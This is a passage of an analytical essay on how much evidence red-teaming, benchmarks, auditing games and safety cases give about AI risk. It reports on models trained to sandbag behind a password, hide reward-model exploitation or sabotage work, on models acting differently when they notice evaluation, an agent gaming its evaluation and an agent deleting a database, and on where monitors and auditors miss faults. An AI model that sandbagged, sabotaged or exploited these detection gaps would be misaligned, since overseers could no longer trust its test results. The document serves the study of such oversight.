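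The two results carry equal weight, half a bit each, at a failure rate of about 0.13%. Kaur calls this the *crossing rate* and says that above it a clean sheet is the stronger evidence, while below it a single failure is. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it would be about 0.0007%.

Kaur's description is correct about the size of the evidence but could easily mislead, because a single failure is also reassuring if a dangerous model's failure rate is above 0.27%. At a rate of 1%, a dangerous model should fail about five times in 520 trials and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure suggests that the model is acceptable. The rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than no failures.

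The weights also depend on how good an acceptable model has to be. If its failure rate had to be a tenth of the dangerous model's instead of half, one failure at 0.1% would carry 2.65 bits and finding no failures would carry 0.68. A developer could play down a failure by choosing two hypotheses with similar failure rates.

An upper bound on the harm rate avoids this choice. A model with a harm rate of 0.57% would get through 520 independent trials without a failure only 5% of the time, so a run with no failures rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.) The bound is valid but weak if a much lower rate would already be dangerous. A model that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

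### The most that a test can show

The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's term for the largest shift in belief that any result could justify within a given budget. Incriminating and reassuring results have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is no harmful replies at all, so a developer can calculate the ceiling on reassurance before running the test. With AdvBench and a harm rate of 0.1%, that ceiling is 0.375 bits, and no later summary or regrouping of the results can raise it. A judge that also counted borderline replies could raise it, because the test would be counting a more common event.

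The same formula, run backwards, gives the number of independent prompts that a clean sheet needs:

| What the clean sheet should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of danger to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
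| Cut the odds of danger to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time the harm rate falls tenfold, the test needs about ten times as many prompts. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a test that finds no harmful responses can't halve the odds once the rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare. For any harm that is, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

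As in the cost-loss model, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, needs evidence that lowers those odds to 1 to 100. AdvBench is too small to provide that evidence, even at a harm rate of 1%.

### What counts as one trial

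More discriminating tests can provide far more reassurance than extra prompts. One clean campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 provides as much as about 4,400 prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But counting the wrong thing can easily exaggerate such a result.

Suppose the tester sent 100 messages during that campaign. She chose each one after reading the reply to the last, so they count as a single attempt. Using *n* = 100 in the formula would give 317 bits instead of 3.17. Kaur defines a second trial as one that starts from the beginning with another operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Even then, the results may be correlated if two testers learned their methods from the same handbook.

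Fixed prompts can be linked as well. Authors often write many of them as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If AdvBench consisted of families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the equivalent would be about 153. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, but either figure would leave AdvBench short of the 299 trials in the second row of the table, even though its raw count is well above that.

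AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, which earlier researchers removed by adopting a subset of only 50 requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used the same subset in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If a model had no failures on 50 independent requests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%, ten times the bound from 520.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur points out that the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and that the card didn't state how many were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that produced any harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

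### Eight suites compared

Kaur checked whether eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts, are large enough to support various claims. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to detect a harm rate of 0.1% as reliably.

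Detecting an improvement is harder than certifying a single model. If a new model halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench would detect the change 23% of the time, and a comparison on the largest suite 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer who finds "no significant difference" between two models on AdvBench has therefore learned little about whether one has twice the harm rate of the other.

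These percentages depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, because developers have published few real ones. The comparison also puts very different suites on one scale. For XSTest, Kaur used 250 harmless requests, which test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur included both because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim, but a perfect score on either would not establish any upper limit on how often a model gives harmful replies.

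A large test suite isn't enough if its prompts differ from those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is partly because most users aren't trying to cause harm. A comparison with real attacks would matter more, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them. Until someone makes that comparison, the 0.57% bound applies only to requests like those in AdvBench.

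### Positive controls

The tester cannot use any of these calculations to distinguish a safe model from a weak test unless she knows *q*₁. To measure it, she needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the fault. Researchers can create one by planting the fault.

If she tries her procedure on 20 such systems and detects the fault in 18, a later clean result is worth 3.2 bits when *q*₀ is 5%. If she detects it in only 6, the same result is worth 0.4 bits. Because 20 systems is a small sample, detecting 18 is compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%, so the clean result could be worth between 1.6 and 6.3 bits. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch these models.

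A control also has to resemble the model under test. If that model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the control doesn't, the measured *q*₁ is too high. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of models doing so unprompted and found no stated intention to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. The institute acknowledged its automated monitor could have missed other cases.

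The other rate, *q*₀, is harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable, and a model with a clean record may have a fault that nobody has found yet. An upper limit is still useful. If the tester can show that *q*₀ is at most 20%, and *q*₁ is 90%, a finding provides at least 2.2 bits of evidence and a clean result at least 3.

Both rates depend on the whole procedure, including the instructions to the testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using AI testers to attack five models. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different harms at different levels of detail, which gave 45 versions and about 20,800 usable results. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of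 target model.

The length of the instructions also mattered. Instructions with examples of harm had a higher success rate (21.7%) than those without (14.4%), but the experiment can't show that the examples were the cause, because they came from particular exercises that also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that testers should disclose what they were asked to do. For the same reason, a tester should use the same instructions on her positive control as on the model she is assessing.

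### Comparing attack success rates

Many reports give an *attack success rate*, usually the share of harmful requests for which testers obtained a harmful reply. People use these rates to rank models by safety. Chouldechova and colleagues say that for such a comparison, the rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and estimate them accurately (*measurement validity*).

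Testers often break the first condition by allowing the methods different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The gap could therefore have come largely from the difference in the number of tries.

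Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of tries can reverse the ranking of two methods. In their first comparison, one method beat the other by 64% to 32%. After the change, it lost by 16% to 66%.

The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful or if the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had counted as breaches of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found one clear breach, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. An attack that got a model to answer all ten would have had a 100% success rate, even though the model's developer might have allowed most of the replies.

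Judging is usually automatic, and judges can disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues had several judges grade replies from three models. For one method, a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 merely restated the request, so the absence of a refusal was almost no evidence that the model had helped.

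A judge can also favour one model while being equally accurate on both. If a share *α* of replies is truly harmful, the measured rate will on average be

(share of harmful replies caught) × *α* + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's replies are harmful and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, while for the second model it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. They recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model.

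False alarms are even more of a problem for rare harms. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. More than nine in ten of the reported successes will be errors, so someone has to read the flagged replies before the report is published.

### What a report should contain

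Recent standards for AI testing mostly concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Under it, a developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability, how many questions it used and how uncertain the score is. It should also say what would prove its conclusions wrong and whether it recorded those conditions in advance. The standard doesn't cover red-team reports, though these requirements would suit them too.

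Government guidance has a similar gap. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on running benchmarks and reporting the results, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Another NIST document offers statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out both red teaming and the interpretation of results. A technical specification on red teaming from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC was still under development in January, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

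Kaur's reporting template is meant for clean results, and a developer would fill it in once for each kind of harm and each model. An invented example for the email assistant, using the template's main entries for a red-team campaign, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The assistant sends an outsider confidential text from a message that the outsider never received |
| Procedure and trial unit | One tester works on the assistant for two days, and each such campaign is one trial |
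| Trials and findings | Three campaigns by different testers, no leaks |
| *q*₁, from a positive control | 0.8 (leaks in 16 of 20 campaigns against an older version with a known fault) |
| *q*₀ | 0.1 (leaks in 2 of 20 campaigns against a version already judged acceptable) |
| Likelihood ratio | (0.2 ÷ 0.9)³, or about 1/91 |
| Threshold, fixed in advance | 1/50, because releasing a dangerous version would cost 50 times as much as a delay, and the odds beforehand were even |
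| Claim | The evidence is strong enough for release, provided that any fault in the new version is as easy to find as the old one |

For a fixed set of prompts, the template also includes the number of replies per prompt, the correlation between similar prompts and the upper bound on the harm rate. Developers should add the smallest difference the test could have detected, how far its prompts are from real use, and whether the harm may be too rare to rule out even when a test finds none.

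Developers already have many of these figures, but Kaur's preliminary review suggests that they seldom publish them. Across nine documents from 2023 to 2025, only one yes-or-no harm measure came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None reported how strongly the results of similar prompts were linked.

Completing the template doesn't make the claim correct. In the example, 16 detections in 20 campaigns are compatible with a true *q*₁ as low as 56%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1/9, well short of the threshold, and the company would need more clean campaigns to make the same claim. Because the entries are public, a reader who doubts the 0.8 can do the same calculation.

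## Testing warnings against planted faults and later failures

A reader would want to know how a tester's earlier warnings turned out before relying on new ones. The general measure is how much the warnings improve someone's predictions of failures, in Brier score or in bits. Calculating this requires knowing which systems really had the fault, and for most AI systems nobody knows. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by deliberately training faults into models, withholding test results for forecasters to predict, and using records of past incidents.

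### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model and another tries to identify it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic later used methods from the game to audit real models.

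People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have built AI auditors that can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found the Marks objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, though the company had also used this game to develop the auditor. Another Anthropic auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many worrying conversations, which a person then had to read.

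AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questions a model, then submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the tested model more honest lowered it to 22.3%. With this tool, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

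Wrong guesses don't lower the investigator's final score, and every model in the set has a planted fault. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could submit the same ten for every model and succeed 71% of the time without examining any model. The investigator couldn't do this because it had to think of its own hypotheses, but the benchmark still can't measure how often it would report a fault in a model that has none.

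### Why some of the models must be fault-free

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included fault-free models for this reason. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. A model called Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises.

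The other three had no faults but looked odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so its ordinary scores could look too low for its size.

The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

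| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | fault-free | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | fault-free | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | fault-free | 95% | 95% |

These figures give Brier scores of 0.63 and then 0.45. Guessing 50% for every model would have scored 0.25, so a reader would have predicted better without the auditors' help. Accusing all five models would have been right twice, compared with the auditors' one correct verdict in the first phase and two in the second. It would have produced a perfect record if the set had contained only Cedar and Oak.

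The rules of the game may have made the auditors look worse than they were. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every fault-free model. An auditor who honestly reported 70% for a model couldn't win, whether or not that model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence. A proper scoring rule would have removed the incentive to do so.

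Training a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most effective technique. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises during the game. It also improved some fault-free models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A developer can still use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing whether there was any.

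Auditors did much better in a game with less subtle faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it, and added two fault-free models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others, which implies a Brier score of at most about 0.10. Giving the base rate of 60% for every model would have scored 0.24. Five models are a small sample, though, and coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32.

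The automated auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among some 2,100 conversations, many showing milder misbehaviour. The fault-free models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out if the fault-free models had behaved as well as the released ones. The choice of fault-free models therefore affects both how hard the test is and whether it can measure false alarms.

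A detector's first test can miss this problem if the harmless cases in the test differ from those in ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory. Its designers first measured false alarms on sessions in which an attack had failed. They then tested it on ordinary sessions with 13 models, and it flagged 41.2% of those sessions. The detector flagged any harmless session in which the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message.

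AI auditors can avoid both misses and false alarms when a fault is blatant. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), three auditors from different companies each flagged all five runs in which an AI agent had gamed its evaluation. They flagged none of 40 other runs, and people who checked a sample of those reports agreed with them. But five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%.

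### Critics that find more and invent more

An AI critic reads another system's work and lists its faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to review code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

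Any detector that gives a suspicion score faces a similar trade-off, because lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. A common summary of performance across thresholds is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fault-free one, with ties counted as half. A detector that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

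A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most faults at a tolerable false-alarm rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested three methods for detecting when eight models lied about their hidden goals. Two examined the models' internal activity, and one relied on the models' own reports. The median AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.94, but with the false-alarm rate capped at 2%, the methods caught only 39% to 43% of the lies. If only one answer in 100 were a lie, most flagged answers would be honest.

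Newer results suggest that AI auditors may invent few faults themselves but repeat others' false alarms. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six AI agents, each of which worked for a company, handled one step and filed a report. He planted a defect at one of the first five steps, ran a matching case without one, and had an AI auditor read the reports.

The auditor reported no defects in 7,996 fault-free cases where no agent had raised an alarm. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of cases with one agent model and 62.6% with another. When an earlier version of the instructions told the auditor that a defect existed, the auditor accepted this false premise in 62.3% and 83.3% of the fault-free cases without an alarm. Auditors who know that every model in a game has a fault also start out expecting to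 find one.

When a document was missing, one of the agent models gave nearly the same warning every time. It named the first step as the source in 95% of cases, so its answers carried only 0.046 of the roughly 2.3 bits needed to identify the true source. Arslan then deleted the line naming a suspected source from each report and left the evidence in place. With this agent model, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in cases where the agents had been wrong, and fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had been right. A tester could therefore record her evidence and verdict in separate fields, so that a second auditor can examine the evidence before seeing the verdict.

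### Predicting which inputs will fail

Models also fail without planted faults, and test results contain thousands of examples. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses these to test *assessors*, programs that forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly. The assessor sees the question but not the model's answer. It learns from part of a large question set, then makes forecasts for the rest and for 5,761 questions from a different set. The second set tests whether assessors can handle new kinds of task, which earlier ones often struggled with.

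Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a driving system that detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night with one that misses fewer overall, but at random. A driver can take over from the first system at night but can't know when to take over from the second. The more predictable system may be safer even though it makes more mistakes.

PredictaBoard scores assessors, which forecast whether a model will answer correctly, using the Brier score, the AUROC and a version of the Brier score that gives zero to an assessor that always forecasts the model's average accuracy. In an illustration with two made-up systems, one answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other answers 50% correctly, but its assessor scores 0.029. Always forecasting the average would score about 0.22 for the first system and 0.25 for the second, so the assessors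 reduce the Brier score by about 41% and 88%.

PredictaBoard also reports the share of questions that an operator could let through while keeping errors below a chosen limit, such as 5%. A good score on this measure requires both a capable model and informative warnings. Ranking systems by their assessors' scores alone would reward a model that always fails, because its failures are perfectly predictable.

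People seem to be poor assessors. In a 2024 test cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes rating how much each task demands of various general abilities and using the ratings to forecast a model's success. It reports that the ratings predict success well even on new tasks and benchmarks, whereas average benchmark scores are little help in predicting success on individual questions. The ratings can also explain a warning, for instance by showing that a task needs more of some ability than the model has.

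### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

The upper bound on the harm rate from a clean test uses only the fact that no harm occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured how close each prompt came to producing the harmful behavior.

For each prompt, they estimated *p*, the probability that the model would produce a harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They could usually calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. They took the ten highest values and converted each to −ln(−ln *p*). On this scale, the highest values tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line forecasts the highest *p* in a much larger set of prompts.

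In one comparison, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the misuse settings, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Developers should therefore treat any single forecast of this kind with caution.

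The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so Jones and colleagues' method tends to overestimate it and the simpler one tends to underestimate it.

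They also tested whether the forecasts could pick the more effective of two ways to spend a fixed budget, either generating many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. The forecasts picked correctly in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

In all these tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, and the large set was at most 1,000 times the size of the small one. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts are against real attackers, who change their prompts when the first ones fail.

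### Incident records

Incident databases record failures from real use, so they seem to be an obvious source of known outcomes. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built *RiskLens*, a tool for early-stage product teams that searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a new AI product. It compares features such as the type of technology and the field of use, as well as the wording of the descriptions. For an email marketing tool, it returned an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A search based on wording alone returned one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user.

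A language model compared the two methods' recommendations and preferred those from RiskLens 86.2% of the time, and 85.3% of the time for products from the following 20 months. These percentages measure how relevant the recommendations seemed, and nobody checked whether the products later failed in the ways the incidents suggested. The same language model had supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, although its preferences matched a human rater's in 86% of 50 sampled comparisons.

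Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment before and after using the system. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 questions, including those about clarity and confidence. Seven found the combination of product-specific scenarios and suggested precautions most helpful, and six preferred all the features together. Some said ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency helped them decide which risks to address first. The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from spending more time on the plan.

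The same data show why incident records give poor base rates. The first batch contains 346 incidents over 18 months, and the second contains 1,688 over 20 months, more than four times as many per month. AI failures may have become more common, but people may also have used AI more, reported more failures or searched for them more thoroughly. Nobody counted how often people used the systems without trouble. Dividing by the number of new products in each batch would be meaningless because the incidents and products come from separate collections. It would give about 0.04 incidents per product in the first batch and 2.2 in the second.

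Incident 1672 has the same limitation. It records that an agent deleted Lemos's database, but not how many other operators ran the agent safely. Such a record can show a hit or a miss but not a false alarm, because a product with no recorded incident may have failed without anyone reporting it. A company that scored its warnings only against incident databases could therefore report only a hit rate.

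### From planted faults to natural ones

Success on planted faults sometimes carries over to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics largely on bugs that people had inserted into code, yet human judges preferred the critics' reviews to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Anthropic's automated auditor also found behaviours in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, so it can find some natural faults, but nobody can calculate what share it found without a full list of the model's faults.

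The way researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the auditor's skill. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% for models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by using seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method.

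Techniques for reading a model's internal activity still varied greatly in how well they found the quirks. They often did worse when Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. They usually did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model. The detection rate for conventionally planted faults could therefore be higher than the rate for natural faults.

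The score on planted faults could also be too low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault often damages a model's other abilities. Among 19 models, one technique for reading internal activity found the planted fault more easily in those with less damage. Taylor and colleagues also point out that their sandbaggers didn't reason openly about underperforming. A model that decided to sandbag by itself might write down its reasons, and an auditor could read them.

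Some planted faults may barely show in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. An auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six would be marked as missing a fault, even though a user might never have encountered it.

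Developers could rely less on planted faults by recording each auditor's predictions before releasing a model and scoring them against what users and later testers find. They would have to check a random sample of deployments as well as the reported failures, or they would again fail to count false alarms.

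## Safety cases and company risk reports

Developers must decide whether to release a model before they know how it will behave in use. Many now publish their reasons, which outsiders can examine long before any failure. A conclusion such as "the risk is low" can be right even if the evidence for it was worthless, so readers need to check both what the conclusion means and how well the evidence supports it.

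### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case has a main claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. For the invented coding agent, the main claim might be that at most one customer in 1,000 will permanently lose data to it in the first month. The argument could be that the sandbox keeps the agent away from live data and that nearly all customers leave the sandbox on. The evidence might include attempts to break the sandbox and usage records from the previous version.

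An honest safety case also records doubts, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. A defeater such as "the sandbox may not protect every customer" is as safe for its author as the warning that an AI "may take harmful actions". It is true of any sandbox, and a reader can't tell from it what would have to happen for the main claim to fail.

Suppose the agent permanently destroys data at 5% of sites without a sandbox and at none with one. The main claim then fails if more than 2% of customers switch the sandbox off, because 5% of 2% is one in 1,000. A developer who writes this down has identified the claim at risk and the finding that would defeat it, and someone can then check what share of customers have switched the sandbox off. If the share is 1%, the developer can resolve the doubt, but if it is 6%, the safety case needs a different argument.

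Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for such doubts part of Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and checking safety cases. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write product code for its robots, which work alongside people. One claim relied on a take-down after someone found a problem. They raised three challenges to this claim, all about timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim was in force, and code in products already shipped. An engineer can investigate each of these. For example, if robots in the field take a month to update, a plan to respond within a day doesn't cover them.

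The same study points out that a company like this would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could include in its own safety case. Frontier AI developers don't currently supply safety cases for their models, so the company has to guess at part of the evidence.

### Evidence that fits both a claim and its denial

Evidence can agree with a claim and still give it almost no support. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore weigh evidence with *confirmation measures*, formulas from the philosophy of science for how far evidence *E* favours a claim *C* over its denial. Two common ones are:

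- Good's measure = log [P(*E* if *C* is true) ÷ P(*E* if *C* is false)]
- Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure = [P(*E* if *C* is true) − P(*E* if *C* is false)] ÷ [P(*E* if *C* is true) + P(*E* if *C* is false)]

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used for red-team findings, with the probability of the evidence given the safety claim in the numerator. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure runs from −1, when the evidence refutes the claim, to 1, when the evidence proves it. Both measures are zero if the evidence is equally probable whether or not the claim is true.

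Take the claim that the agent's sandbox blocks every deletion of live data, with two pieces of evidence and invented probabilities:

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | If it is false | Good's measure | Kemeny and Oppenheim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customer complained in the first month | 98% | 90% | 0.12 bits | 0.04 |
| Outside testers tried for two weeks to delete live data and reported no success | 96% | 12% | 3 bits | 0.78 |

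An assessor who was 70% sure of the claim should be 72% sure after the quiet month and 95% sure after the failed attack. Another assessor who was already 95% sure could cite the quiet month and report "95% confidence, supported by a month of customer use". The sentence would be accurate, though nearly all the confidence came from elsewhere. A safety case should therefore give the weight of each piece of evidence as well as the final confidence.

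The "if it is false" column is usually harder to fill in. It requires an estimate of how often a faulty sandbox would produce the same quiet month, and positive controls are the best way to get one. Even a rough estimate can show that a piece of evidence is useless.

### "We cannot rule this out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, meant to prevent theft of the model and its misuse for biological and similar weapons. The company hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help with such weapons, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

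OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability.

Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

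When a company writes "we cannot rule this out" in a risk report, that conclusion depends on the test as well as the model. The model may have failed to get a clean result because it has become dangerous, or because the test was so easy that even a harmless model would get a high score. In the second case, the result is almost no evidence of danger, just like a red-team finding that testers would get from any model.

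Readers can tell these situations apart if the developer publishes the result that would have ruled the ability out, along with earlier models' results. Suppose novices in a trial use a model to plan a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and the developer writes beforehand that it will consider the ability absent if they complete fewer than 30% of the steps. If novices completed 12%, 15% and 21% with the last three models and 44% with the new one, the developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" the ability reflects a real change. If they completed more than 30% with all four, the developer would have had to make the same statement about every model.

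Anthropic's 2025 decision was informative in this respect because earlier models had passed. Besides noting the missing limit in its statement about Mythos 5, METR also said that the model had generally done better than an early version of its predecessor, that progress looked roughly in line with the trend, and that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

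The case for acting on "cannot rule out" is strong even when the phrase tells readers little. If a developer waits for proof that its model can help someone build a weapon, the proof may come from an attack. Tests can also understate what a model can do, since outsiders have more time than the testers and may find better ways to use it. A definite answer could require long trials with human participants, and the company might replace the model before they finish.

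The precautionary rule also makes the developer bear the uncertainty, because safeguards stay in place until a test gives a convincing negative result. This gives the developer a reason to build a better test. If safeguards applied only after a positive finding, a developer could avoid them by testing badly.

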